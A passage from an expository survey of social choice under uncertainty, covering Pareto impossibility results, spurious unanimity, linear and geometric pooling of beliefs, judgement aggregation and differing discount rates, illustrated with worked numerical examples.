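Real people often violate expected utility theory, but Mongin and Pivato (2015), in *Ranking multidimensional alternatives and uncertain prospects*, and Zuber (2016), in *Harsanyi’s theorem without the sure-thing principle*, independently found that requiring less of people and of society makes matters worse. Zuber assumes that everyone's ranking of acts, including society's, is complete, transitive and continuous. It must also satisfy dominance, so that one act is strictly better than another if its result is never worse and is better in some state. He requires independence only for lotteries with known probabilities. If strong Pareto holds and each person cares about something that nobody else cares about, then everyone must maximise subjective expected utility with the same probabilities.

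An impossibility can arise even when people agree about the probabilities. Suppose Ana and Ben both think that the chance of rain is somewhere between 40% and 60%, and both are cautious, so they judge an act by its expected utility in the worst case. Under the weather plan, Ana gets her item if it rains and Ben gets his if it stays dry. Each assigns a utility of 1 to getting their item and 0 to not getting it. Ana's worst case is a 40% chance of rain and Ben's is a 40% chance of dry weather, so each values the plan at 0.4. Tossing a fair coin to decide who gets their item is worth 0.5 to each, so both prefer the coin, and strong Pareto requires society to prefer it too. But if society gives them equal weight, it is indifferent between Ana getting her item and Ben getting his, so dominance requires it to be indifferent between the weather plan and the coin.

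Zuber's proof relies on both ex ante and ex post evaluation. Pareto lets us work person by person, and dominance state by state. The two methods agree only if society's value is a sum of separate contributions, one for each person in each state, so each person's own value must also be a sum over states. Ana's caution doesn't fit this pattern, because the painting is worth 0.4 to her if she gets it only in the rain, 0.4 if only in dry weather, but 1 if she gets it in both.

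Zuber points out that we could give up dominance instead. People who share Diamond's view about fair chances already do this, but they then face the problem of a planner who wants to change her mind once the uncertainty resolves.

### Beliefs that are not precise

So far, each person has had either exact probabilities or a range with a rule for choosing within it. *Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016) considers people who have a set of plausible probabilities and a firm preference only when every member of the set supports it. If Ana thinks the chance of rain is between 40% and 60%, she firmly prefers one act to another only if it has the higher expected utility at every figure in that range. If each act does better at some figures in the range, she has no firm preference between them, so her ranking can be incomplete.

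Ranges of probabilities leave some room for disagreement. In an example from Danan and colleagues, the French government thinks a European climate policy leaves a 10% to 50% chance of at least 4°C of warming, while the British government thinks the chance is 40% to 60%. The European Commission has to act for both. Danan and colleagues prove that, if tastes are independent, the Commission can follow every firm unanimous preference only if its utility is a weighted sum of the two governments' utilities and its probabilities lie within the range of each government with positive weight. If both have positive weight, the Commission may therefore use only figures from 40% to 50%.

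Suppose the Commission also took a 30% chance of the warming seriously. Consider a gamble that affects only Britain and gives it a utility of 1 if the warming happens and 0 if it doesn't. The alternative is a certain utility of 0.35. Britain firmly prefers the gamble because it estimates the gamble is worth at least 0.4, and France is indifferent, so the Commission must firmly prefer the gamble too. But at a 30% chance the gamble is worth only 0.3, so the Commission does not firmly prefer it. A similar gamble exists for any figure outside the range of anyone who counts.

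If the French range were 10% to 30%, it would not overlap with the British one, and the Commission would have to give one of the governments no weight. Also, if someone with a single precise estimate has any weight, society must adopt her estimate, however cautious everyone else is. So the rule rewards overconfidence, which seems a serious defect in policy areas where the experts offer only ranges.

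Ranges have sharp edges, and Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, lets plausibility vary by degree. Each person gives every probability distribution p a penalty c(p), which is zero for the distributions she finds most plausible and larger for less plausible ones. She finds act f at least as good as act g if, for every p,

expected utility of f under p + c(p) ≥ expected utility of g under p.

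A distribution she considers far-fetched has a large penalty, so it can block her preference for f only if f does very badly under it. If every penalty is either zero or infinite, the model reduces to Danan and colleagues' sets.

Nakamura proves that this flexibility doesn't help people whose views are merely close. If their tastes are independent, society can satisfy the Pareto principle and give everyone a positive weight only if there is a distribution that all of them find *most* plausible. It isn't enough for everyone to find the same distribution quite plausible.

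Suppose France's most plausible figure for the chance of warming is 45% and Britain's is 50%. Let Britain's penalty for a probability p be 10(p − 0.5)², which is only 0.025 at 45%. Britain now chooses between the same gamble and a certain utility of 0.47. The left-hand side of its test, p + 10(p − 0.5)², is never below 0.475, so Britain prefers the gamble. If the Commission found 45% most plausible, its penalty there would be zero, so it would value the gamble at no more than 0.45 and would not prefer it. A gamble that affects only France can rule out 50% in the same way. Nakamura proves in general that such a gamble exists whenever society's penalty for a distribution is lower than someone's weighted penalty.

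These agents can even have intransitive preferences, so the impossibility holds under assumptions much weaker than ordinary rationality. Nakamura also notes a parallel result about markets. When the total to be shared is certain, people have no mutually attractive bets if and only if they share a most plausible distribution. The weather plan is an example of a mutually attractive bet. When people's beliefs differ enough for a bet to attract everyone, a society with beliefs of its own may see no gain in it.

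Incomplete preferences also raise the question of what counts as agreement. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura (2025) study a version of the Pareto principle that also covers people who have not expressed an opinion. In most cases, this principle makes one person's tastes decisive, even if everyone has the same set of probabilities. They attribute this result to spurious unanimity, where people agree on a choice for conflicting reasons.

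### Weights that follow people's forecasts

We can keep the full ex ante Pareto principle if we don't require society to have a single set of probabilities. Society then ranks acts by a weighted sum of everyone's expected utilities, each calculated with that person's own probabilities. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what this means for an agent, such as a jointly owned machine, that makes a sequence of decisions as it learns more.

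In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) give the example of a robot that will divide a cake between two people. Each person has a utility of 30 for the whole cake, 20 for half and 0 for none. One is 90% sure that the cake will be red and the other is 90% sure that it will be green, though neither cares about the colour. If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever guessed the colour correctly, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy.

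A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can't follow it. If the first person's share of the weight is below a third, the robot gives the whole cake to the second person. If the share is between a third and two thirds, it halves the cake, and if the share is above two thirds, it gives the whole cake to the first person. The colour matters only when two options tie, and breaking ties by colour never gives both people 27.

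Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, state the general rule. After each observation, the agent multiplies a person's weight by the probability she gave to what happened. It continues to use her own beliefs, updated on the evidence, to judge what would be good for her. If Ana and Ben start with equal weights and it rains, the calculation is:

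| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Weight before | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability given to rain | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weight after, scaled to sum to 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

This is the 4 to 1 ratio that no single social utility function could provide. If the siblings now have to share a cake, with the same utilities as the people in the example, the rule gives it all to Ana, because that scores 0.8 × 30 = 24, while halving it scores 20 and giving it all to Ben scores 6. If each sibling repeats their forecast for the next day, whatever today's weather, a second day of rain raises the ratio to 16 to 1, while a dry day makes the weights equal again. People with the same beliefs always give the same probability to what happens, so their weights never change, and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's fixed sum.

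The calculation looks like Bayes' rule because the proof treats the disagreement as uncertainty about a coin toss, weighted by the starting weights. If the coin lands on Ana's side, the world works as Ana thinks and Ana's utility is the one to maximise; otherwise, Ben's beliefs and utility apply. A plan that is best for an agent who can't see the coin is also best by the weighted sum. When it rains, this agent becomes more confident that the coin landed on Ana's side. The more accurate forecaster therefore gains influence over the agent's aims as well as its predictions.

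Desai and colleagues tested the rule in a small simulated grid with two goals. One person wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes that its moves always succeed. The other wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that each move fails a fifth of the time. When moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successes in a row. When moves could fail, the agent's first move failed. The first person had given that event no chance, so her weight fell to zero and no later event could restore it.

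Once a bet is settled, the loser has a reason to leave. In the first simulation, the second person's expected reward stayed high until the agent turned, then dropped sharply. Critch and Russell also assume that people know one another's beliefs from the start and still disagree, so no one can complain of having been misinformed. With that assumption, the rule makes sense as a contract between people who are free to bet. It is harder to accept as a standard for a planner, because if Ben needs medical care, being wrong about the rain doesn't make his need less urgent.

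A group can instead keep a single belief and satisfy a weaker Pareto condition. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, requires the group to maximise expected utility and update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Under minimal Pareto and continuity conditions, the group must add its members' utilities but combine their probabilities geometrically, by raising each to a power and multiplying the results.

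Averaging probabilities can make a group's forecasts inconsistent when new evidence arrives. Ana's 80% and Ben's 20% average 50%. Suppose the siblings then see a dark cloud, which both think is four times as likely if rain is coming as if it isn't. Ana moves to 94% and Ben stands at 50%, so the new average is 72%, but a group that started at 50% should have moved to 80%. Geometric pooling with equal powers avoids this inconsistency by multiplying the siblings' odds and taking the square root. Odds of 4 to 1 and 1 to 4 combine to even odds before the cloud, and odds of 16 to 1 and 1 to 1 combine to 4 to 1 after it, which is 80%. But if the group gives the siblings' utilities equal weight, it still chooses the chance plan even though both siblings prefer the weather plan.

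## Which unanimous agreements should bind society

Both siblings prefer the weather plan, but Ana likes it because she expects rain and Ben because he doesn't. Under any shared forecast, at least one of them would prefer the chance plan. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this spurious unanimity and argues that it gives society no reason to choose what everyone wants. If that is right, we can escape the impossibility theorems for people with different beliefs by weakening the ex ante Pareto principle, though it is hard to decide which agreements should still count.

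### Agreement for opposite reasons

According to Mongin, a planner who wants to follow the Pareto principle needs reasons for ranking one option above another, and the fact that people prefer it is not a reason. She also may not use her own values, so her reasons have to come from the values of the people whose preferences she is considering. If everyone prefers a plan for the same reasons, she can adopt those reasons. If their reasons conflict, she has to choose between them, and the Pareto principle gives no basis for that choice. Mongin concludes only that the agreement then leaves open whether she should accept the plan.

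Mongin's example is a poor country with old traditions that could build a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. One group expects foreign goods and technology to destroy the old way of life, and wants that to happen. The other group loves the old way of life and expects the bridge to bring only a little more convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin thinks an international organisation should not treat their agreement as a reason to fund it.

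Spurious agreements are easy to produce. Mongin shows that if two people disagree about probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, they agree spuriously on some acts, provided we can divide events finely enough.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give a starker example. Two gentlemen have agreed to fight a duel to the death at dawn, and either can still back down. These are their utilities:

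| | First man wins | No duel | Second man wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man | 1 | 0 | −5 |
| Second man | −5 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose each man is 85% sure that he will win. Each then expects 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.10, which is more than the 0 he gets from backing down. But a man gains from the duel only if his chance of winning is above five in six, and two opponents cannot both have such a chance. Whoever wins, their utilities add up to −4, so under any shared probability their expected utilities also add up to −4. A planner who adds their utilities must therefore prefer that they don't fight, whatever she believes about their chances of winning.

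### The case for following people anyway

Neither duellist is irrational, and each may know exactly how confident the other is. If we overrule them, both will think we have made them worse off. Economists usually treat this as a decisive objection to blocking a voluntary exchange.

*Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2013) shows how hard it is to tell good exchanges from bad ones by their form. Alice and Bob each have an apple and a banana. Alice values an apple as much as two bananas, and Bob values a banana as much as two apples. If Alice takes both apples and Bob takes both bananas, both gain. Ann and Bill each have an asset that will pay $1 next year. Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the stock market will rise by more than 10%, and Bill thinks the chance is one third. They agree that Ann will get both dollars if it does and Bill will get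 both if it doesn't, so each expects $1.33 instead of $1. If we read "apple" as "a dollar if the market rises by more than 10%" and "banana" as "a dollar if it doesn't", the two exchanges are mathematically identical.

Gayer and colleagues think only Alice's trade is clearly an improvement, not Ann and Bill's bet on the market. Evidence about the economy could change Ann's or Bill's mind, while no argument is likely to change how much Alice enjoys apples. The bet favors Ann only if the market's chance of rising is above one half, and it favors Bill only if that chance is below one half. Once we know what the market did, the old probabilities no longer matter, but utilities still do.

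This is a good reason to treat beliefs and tastes differently. But if people's utilities depend on the state, a planner who sees only their choices can't always tell the two apart, or tell whether an agreement is spurious.

Mongin extends his argument to choices without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will both destroy the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants the first effect and tolerates the second, while the other wants the second and tolerates the first. Mongin denies that their agreement binds the planner. This seems too strong, because everybody gets what they prefer on balance and nobody is mistaken, unlike in the duel, where at least one man must be overconfident.

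Gilboa and colleagues claim only that society should not use the men's agreement to justify the duel, not that anyone should stop it. We can therefore let people bet with each other without ranking the bet as a social improvement. But this doesn't help a parent who must choose between the weather plan and the chance plan on the siblings' behalf.

### Agreement about the odds

Gilboa and colleagues restrict the ex ante Pareto principle to lotteries, meaning acts for which everyone agrees on the probability of each possible outcome. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society must be too. People may disagree about the probabilities of other events.

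Assume that everyone, including society, maximises subjective expected utility and that we can divide events as finely as we like. The restricted principle then holds if and only if two things are true:

- Society's utility function is a weighted sum of people's utility functions, plus a constant.
- Society's probabilities are a weighted average of people's probabilities.

The first result is Harsanyi's theorem. The second is more surprising, because the principle doesn't cover cases where people disagree about the odds. To see why it holds, suppose everyone gives some event a 50% chance. One act yields x if the event happens and y if it doesn't, and another act does the reverse. Everyone sees the two acts as the same lottery, so society must be indifferent between them. If society values x and y differently, it must therefore also give the event a 50% chance.

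Now suppose Ana thinks events E and F are each 30% likely, and Ben thinks they are each 60% likely. If events are finely divisible, there is an event G whose probability, for both siblings and for society, is halfway between the probability of E and the probability that F doesn't happen. That is halfway between 30% and 70% for Ana and between 60% and 40% for Ben, so both put G at 50%. Society must then do the same, which it can only do if it gives E and F the same probability. Society's probability for an event therefore depends only on the siblings' probabilities for it, and a similar argument shows that it must be a weighted average of them.

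If all the weights are equal, society puts the probability of rain at 50% and chooses the chance plan. But the principle restricts the weights no more than Pareto indifference did in Harsanyi's theorem, and society could even combine Ana's tastes with Ben's beliefs.

#### Complementary ignorance

Even agreement about the odds can be misleading if people have different information. Mongin gives an example with an urn in which 10% of the balls are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. We then ask each of them for the probability that the number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who drew a white ball will say 10%, because the number is even only if the other person drew one too. If both say 10%, an observer who knows the set-up can work out that both balls were white, so the number is certainly even. Any average of their answers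 would still be 10%.

Mongin uses the urn example to argue against a principle of his own, under which the planner must respect a shared preference if and only if people agree on the rankings of probabilities and utilities behind it. This principle would require the planner to accept unanimous judgements about which of two events is more likely, but in the example both people wrongly think that an odd number is more likely.

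Mongin and Pivato later called this problem complementary ignorance. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl 2020) illustrates it with a race between three horses that at first seem equally likely to win. Ana learns privately that horse 1 can't run, and Ben learns privately that horse 2 can't.

| | Horse 1 | Horse 2 | Horse 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's probabilities | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Ben's probabilities | ½ | 0 | ½ |
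| Equal average | ¼ | ¼ | ½ |
| Implied by both facts together | 0 | 0 | 1 |

One bet pays both siblings a dollar if horse 1 or 2 wins, and a second pays both a dollar if horse 3 wins. Each sibling thinks each bet has a 50% chance of paying, so the restricted principle requires society to be indifferent between them, even though the second is certain to pay.

Brandl points out that the problem disappears if the siblings are able and willing to share what they know. The restricted principle is therefore safest when people still disagree after comparing their evidence. Brandl thinks the duel is plausibly such a case, since the men's confidence need not come from private information.

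### Trades that a shared belief could justify

The restricted principle doesn't apply to most commercial deals, because the parties rarely agree on the exact odds. Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and Schmeidler proposed a principle that covers more of them, called No-Betting Pareto. It counts a trade as an improvement if two conditions hold:

- Everyone affected strictly prefers the trade, judging by their own probabilities.
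- There is at least one set of probabilities that, if they all shared it, would still lead all of them to prefer the trade.

Nobody has to believe the shared probabilities used to justify a deal. In an example from Gayer and colleagues, Agnes has an idea for a company that will be worth $10 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. She thinks it has a 90% chance of success, but it needs $1 million, which is all she has, and she won't risk destitution. Barry, an investor who doesn't mind risk, thinks the chance is only 30%, but he offers to put up the million for half the profit. Agnes gains from this deal at any probability of success above zero, and Barry gains at any probability above about 18%. A shared estimate of 50% would justify the deal, even though neither of them believes it.

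The duel, the weather plan and the stock-market swap all fail the second condition. More generally, if everyone starts with an amount that doesn't depend on what happens, and nobody enjoys risk for its own sake, a trade that only redistributes the total can never meet this condition. Each person would have to expect more than she started with under shared probabilities, which is impossible because the trade doesn't increase the total.

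#### Steps that add up to a bet

Two acceptable trades can add up to an unacceptable one. In an example from Gayer and colleagues, one person is certain that it will rain and another is certain that it won't.

| | First person: rain | First person: dry | Second person: rain | Second person: dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 2 | −1 | −3 | 2 |
| End | 4 | −4 | −4 | 4 |

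Both people prefer the middle position to the start, and the end to the middle. A shared belief that the chance of rain is between 33% and 40% would justify the first step, and one between 60% and 67% would justify the second. But no shared belief justifies going straight from start to end, because the first person needs the chance to be above 50% and the second needs it to be below. A planner who approves both steps has therefore approved a pure bet. Gayer and colleagues prove that this can't happen if every step only redistributes a fixed total.

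#### Whose beliefs count

The shared probabilities can also be absurd. Qu (2017), in *Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance*, describes a bet between Alice and Bob on the filling of a $90 pillow. If the filling is goose down, they resell the pillow for $150 and split the profit. Otherwise they cut it open, and whoever guessed wrong pays for the pillow and gives the other $10.

| Filling | Alice's probability | Bob's probability | Alice gains | Bob gains |
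|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose down | 10% | 10% | $30 | $30 |
| Feather | 10% | 80% | −$100 | $10 |
| Polyester | 80% | 10% | $10 | −$100 |

Each expects to gain $1. The bet passes the No-Betting test, because both would also gain if the chances were 70% for goose down, 20% for feather and 10% for polyester. But Alice and Bob agree that the chance of goose down is only 10%, and at that probability they can expect to lose $75 between them. Qu therefore requires the shared probabilities to match people's own wherever people agree, which rules out the bet.

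Qu's test is better at detecting wasteful bets, but a regulator must know what people believe to use it. For trades that the parties have already accepted, the No-Betting test requires the regulator to know only their utilities. Gayer and colleagues suggest that a regulator could ask the parties to a financial deal for a single set of probabilities under which nobody loses. They think this would be especially useful for institutions that manage other people's money, such as pension funds.

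Unanimity Pareto, a stricter test than No-Betting, requires a trade to be good for everyone according to each party's beliefs. Suppose Ada has no money but will work 16 hours a day for three years in return for half the profit from her company. She thinks it has a 90% chance of success, and her investor thinks it has a 30% chance. Both would gain if the chance were 90%, so the deal passes the No-Betting test. But if the work isn't worth it to Ada at 30%, the deal fails Unanimity Pareto, because the investor would be profiting from what he considers her mistake. This protects Ada, but it also means she can be stopped from working on her own idea because someone else is pessimistic about it.

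### Agreement to withhold judgement

People with imprecise beliefs may have no firm preference between two options. The Pareto principle does not use this lack of a firm preference, but Kurata and Nakamura argue that it is also information about what people think. Under their principle, if nobody finds one option at least as good as another, society must not either.

In their example, two politicians compare a reform with the status quo, which gives both of them a utility of 0. In one state of the world the reform gives the first politician 30 and the second −70, and in the other state it does the reverse. Both consider any probability from 20% to 80% plausible for the first state. At 80%, the first politician expects 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10 from the reform, so she can't say that the status quo is at least as good. The second politician can't say so either, but only because of probabilities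 near 20%, where the second politician is the one who expects to gain. By the principle, society must not rank the status quo at least as high as the reform. Yet under the reform the politicians' utilities add up to −40 in both states, so a society that weights them equally must prefer the status quo.

The politicians have the same range of probabilities, but each relies on a different part of it, so their agreement is spurious. Agreements like this are why the principle usually makes one person's tastes decisive. But society can give weight to several people if they all have the same single, precise probabilities.

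Kurata and Nakamura therefore limit the principle to options whose possible results everyone ranks the same way. Suppose the reform gives both politicians 30 in the first state and −70 in the second, so it is worthwhile only if the first state is at least 70% likely. One politician puts the chance between 60% and 80%, and the other puts it between 20% and 30%. Neither can say that the reform is at least as good as the status quo. If society adopted 80% as its only estimate, it would approve the reform anyway. To prevent this, the limited principle requires that for any pair of figures, one from each politician's range, such as 60% and 30%, society must treat some weighted average of the two as plausible.

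Even this version can leave a government without guidance, because if nobody can compare two such options, society can't either. Society can have a single, precise estimate only if it is a weighted average of the two politicians' figures, whichever figure we pick from each one's range. Here any estimate from 30% to 60% would do. But if both politicians had the range from 20% to 80%, no estimate would work, because it would have to equal 20% if we picked 20% for both and 80% if we picked 80% for both. Oddly, then, society may have to be less decisive when people share the same doubts than when they disagree.

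The principle has milder consequences when people agree on the probabilities but are unsure of their own tastes. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, give each person a set of utility functions. A person finds one lottery at least as good as another only if all her functions rank it at least as high. Suppose there are two outcomes that everyone's functions rank the same way. The principle then holds if and only if, whenever we pick one function from each person's set, society has a function that is a weighted sum of them. This doesn't force a dictatorship, because society can have many utility functions, each with different weights.

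### Complete rules for combining beliefs and tastes

The weaker principles leave many social rankings open. The restricted principle doesn't fix any weights. If there are at least as many people as outcomes, its result about utilities usually rules out nothing, because almost any utility function is a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions. Brandl derives a rule with no free weights, called belief-averaging and relative utilitarianism. It averages people's probabilities equally and adds their utilities after rescaling each person's to run from zero to one. The average of probabilities excludes anyone who is indifferent between all acts.

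Brandl's result depends mainly on two of its six conditions. The first applies when someone, say Cleo, is indifferent between all acts and society is indifferent between two of them. If Cleo comes to prefer one of the two, and her new probabilities for both acts' possible outcomes match society's old ones, society must come to prefer that act too. The second condition extends Dhillon and Mertens's weak form of IIA from lotteries to acts. The other four are that society is indifferent if everyone is, that nobody can impose her beliefs, that small changes in preferences have small effects, and that the rule treats people alike. With at least three people and four outcomes, only Brandl's rule meets all six conditions, except possibly when people's utility functions are all the same or exactly opposed.

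Brandl contrasts this rule with one by the economist Yves Sprumont. Sprumont's rule uses the same scaled utilities but calculates each person's expected utility with her own probabilities. Suppose one person thinks the chance of rain is 90% and another thinks it is 10%. A gamble gives the first person a utility of 1 and the second 0 if it rains, and the reverse if it doesn't. A safe option gives them 0.9 and 0.8.

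| | Gamble | Safe option |
|---|---|---|
| First person expects | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Second person expects | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Total with their own probabilities (Sprumont) | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Total with the averaged probability of 50% (Brandl) | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Sprumont's rule satisfies the full Pareto principle and selects the gamble, but society's ranking is then not based on a single belief. Brandl's rule gives society a single belief but overrides an agreement that depends on conflicting forecasts. Both rules have the problems that come with scaling everyone's utilities from zero to one.

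#### Combining forecasts before or after the news

Because Brandl's rule averages probabilities, it has the problem that the siblings met when they saw the dark cloud: the result depends on whether they update before or after averaging. Their forecasts for another race show where the difference comes from:

| | Horse 1 | Horse 2 | Horse 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Ben | 10% | 10% | 80% |
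| Average | 35% | 15% | 50% |

Horse 3 then drops out. If we average the siblings' forecasts and then update, horse 1's chance is 35/50 = 70%. If the siblings update first, Ana gives horse 1 a 75% chance and Ben gives it 50%, for an average of 62.5%. A group might therefore pay 66 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if horse 1 wins when it averages its forecasts before the news, but refuse when it averages them afterward.

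The two figures differ because Ana had given the remaining horses a total probability of 80% and Ben 20%. If we average first, the news multiplies Ana's weight relative to Ben's by four.

Geometric averaging again avoids this. Ana thinks horse 1 is three times as likely to win as horse 2, and Ben thinks they are equally likely, so the combined ratio is √(3 × 1), or about 1.73. The news about horse 3 doesn't change either sibling's ratio, so horse 1's chance is 63.4% whether we combine or update first.

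Dietrich says that rules combining both beliefs and utilities linearly achieve only "static rationality", because society maximises expected utility at each moment but doesn't update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. According to Brandl, the weights in Dietrich's own rule may depend on people's tastes but not on their beliefs.

Linear averaging can still be consistent for some kinds of news. *Consensus in Motion* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) considers groups that start with a "common ground" of propositions whose probabilities everyone accepts, and that learn only about those propositions. If Ana and Ben had both given horse 3 a 20% chance, its withdrawal would not have shifted the weight towards either of them, and the order would not have mattered.

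Geometric averaging also handles complementary ignorance in the first race. Ana rules out horse 1 and Ben rules out horse 2, so the product of their probabilities is zero for each of those horses, and horse 3 gets 100%. But a horse also gets zero if one person rules it out by mistake, and the method gives no answer if every horse has been ruled out by somebody.

The result can also depend on how finely we describe the possibilities. In the urn example, the geometric average of two 10% forecasts is 10%. If we instead ask each person about all four combinations of balls, geometric averaging gives the correct answer, that both were white.

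Neither kind of average is a substitute for pooling the evidence. Suppose two people start at 50%, see independent pieces of evidence, and each move to 80%. Both averages are 80%, but someone who had seen both pieces of evidence would be at 94%.

### Agreeing on a verdict but not on the reasons

A group that insists on good reasons for its decisions can overrule all its members. In *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, Nehring (2005) describes three judges who must decide whether a defendant owes damages. By law, he owes them if and only if he had a duty of care, was negligent and caused the harm.

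| | Duty | Negligence | Causation | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? |

If the panel votes on each question and then applies the law, it awards damages that every judge opposes. It could avoid this conflict by requiring more than two thirds of the votes on each question, but this remedy doesn't work for more complicated decisions. Suppose there are at least four criteria, and the number a candidate must meet is more than one but less than the total. Nehring proves that any method that settles each criterion separately then either has a dictator or sometimes overrules a unanimous verdict. The same is true for any decision that depends on at least five criteria, if no single one is necessary or sufficient and meeting a criterion never counts against the candidate.

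The conflict can also arise when people want the same thing but assign different probabilities. Suppose two investors share the profits from a project that returns ten times its cost if two independent events both happen, and nothing otherwise. One investor gives the events chances of 90% and 10%, and the other gives them the reverse. Each puts the chance of success at 9%, so neither wants to invest. But if the group gives each event a 50% chance, the project has a 25% chance of success and looks like an excellent investment.

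In this example, the linear and geometric methods give different results when we average the investors' probabilities for all four combinations of events. The linear method keeps the chance of success at 9%, as the restricted Pareto principle requires, but it makes the events dependent, although both investors consider them independent. The geometric method keeps them independent but raises the chance of success to 25%.

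With more events, changing the formula doesn't help. Suppose a project succeeds if both events in at least one of three pairs happen, and all six events are independent. Three people each give two events a 90% chance and the other four a 10% chance, and no two people favour the same event. If each person's two favoured events form a pair, everyone puts the project's chance of success at about 81%. If they come from different pairs, everyone puts it at about 18%. In both cases, every event gets one forecast of 90% and two of 10%, so a method that treats people alike and combines the forecasts event by event must reach the same decision. If the project is worthwhile above a 50% chance of success, everyone will disagree with that decision in one of the two cases.

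We could combine judgements on all the questions at once instead of one question at a time. One method chooses the set of findings whose least popular finding has the most support, and it never overrules a unanimous verdict. But in Nehring's seven-judge example, the panel reverses its finding on negligence when two judges change their minds about whether the defendant had a duty of care, even though no judge has changed their mind about negligence. The new finding looks as if it was chosen to justify a verdict the panel had already reached.

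Nehring argues that the Pareto principle is compelling when a group's members are pursuing their own interests, but weak when they share responsibility for a decision. It would be hard to justify making the two investors put their own money into a project that both reject. The judges, by contrast, owe the plaintiff a decision that follows from their findings. This distinction is harder to apply to a government, which is responsible for its decisions but makes them for people whose own interests are at stake.

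## When people discount the future differently

People can want the same things and expect the same results, yet disagree about how long to wait. A person's discount factor is the weight she gives to next period's utility relative to this period's. Suppose Ana's is 0.9 a year and Ben's is 0.5. A unit of utility three years away is worth 0.9³ = 0.729 to Ana today and 0.5³ = 0.125 to Ben.

People often differ in how they discount the future. *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Pakhnin, 2021) cites a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries, in which differences within countries accounted for 86.5% of the variation in patience. Differences also arise within households. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) cites an estimate from Canadian data that the wife of a 65-year-old man has about 50% more years ahead of her than he does, which gives her more reason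 to save.

### How two consistent people become an inconsistent pair

Ana and Ben each discount at a constant rate, so the passage of time alone never changes either sibling's mind. Suppose they decide together by averaging their valuations.

| Weight on utility | Now | In 1 year | In 2 years | In 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| Ben | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Average | 1 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.427 |

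They can hold a family reunion next summer, worth 10 units of utility to each of them, or a bigger one the summer after, worth 13.5. Today, the bigger reunion is worth 0.53 × 13.5 = 7.155 and the smaller one 0.70 × 10 = 7.0, so they plan to wait. When next summer arrives, the smaller reunion is worth 10 and the bigger one, still a year away, is worth 0.70 × 13.5 = 9.45, so they hold the smaller one instead.

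Ana always wanted to wait and Ben never did, but the amount each has at stake changed. Valued today, waiting gives Ana a gain of 1.935 units and Ben a loss of 1.625. Valued a year later, Ana's gain is 2.15 and Ben's loss is 3.25. Ben's loss grows faster as the date approaches because he discounts the future more steeply.

Jackson and Yariv call this pattern present bias. The pair is less patient about near choices than distant ones. In the table, each year's average weight is at first 70% of the previous year's, then 76%, then 81%, rising towards Ana's 90%. They prove that if people have the same tastes, every weighted sum that counts at least two people with different discount factors is present-biased. If people's factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weights are 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. Psychologists and economists call this sequence hyperbolic discounting and often use it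 to describe impulsive individuals. An economist who estimates one set of time preferences for a whole population may therefore find impulsiveness even if nobody in the population is impulsive.

The same problem affects companies. *Equilibrium singular dividend control under ambiguity aggregation of heterogeneous discount rates* (2026) considers a planner who sets dividends for shareholders with different discount rates. Even a plain weighted average of their valuations makes the planner's choices inconsistent over time.

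### Why no constant rate works

Two theorems rule out any way of combining the siblings' preferences that respects unanimous preferences, takes both siblings into account and discounts at a constant rate. Zuber (2011) proved in *Can Social Preferences be both Stationary and Paretian?* that when each person has a separate stream of consumption, society can meet these conditions only if everyone has the same constant discount rate. Jackson and Yariv proved that when people share a single stream, a society that discounts at a constant rate and respects unanimity must use the discount factor of one of its members. If all the members' factors differ, society must adopt that member's preferences entirely.

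When people care about different things, differences in discounting complicate aggregation for much the same reason as disagreements about probabilities. Dates play the role of states of the world, and discount weights play the role of probabilities. The weight on Ana's utility relative to Ben's is 1.8 times as high after one year as it is today, and 3.24 times as high after two. A single social utility function with one set of discount weights would have to keep this relative weight the same at every date.

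The comparison breaks down when people have the same tastes. Disagreement about probabilities is then harmless, since an average of two people's probabilities is itself a set of probabilities. But an average of two constant-rate sequences does not have a constant rate. Feng and Ke (2018), in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, reduce the problem to two equations. If w is Ana's share of the weight, a constant social factor δ would need

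0.9w + 0.5(1 − w) = δ

0.81w + 0.25(1 − w) = δ².

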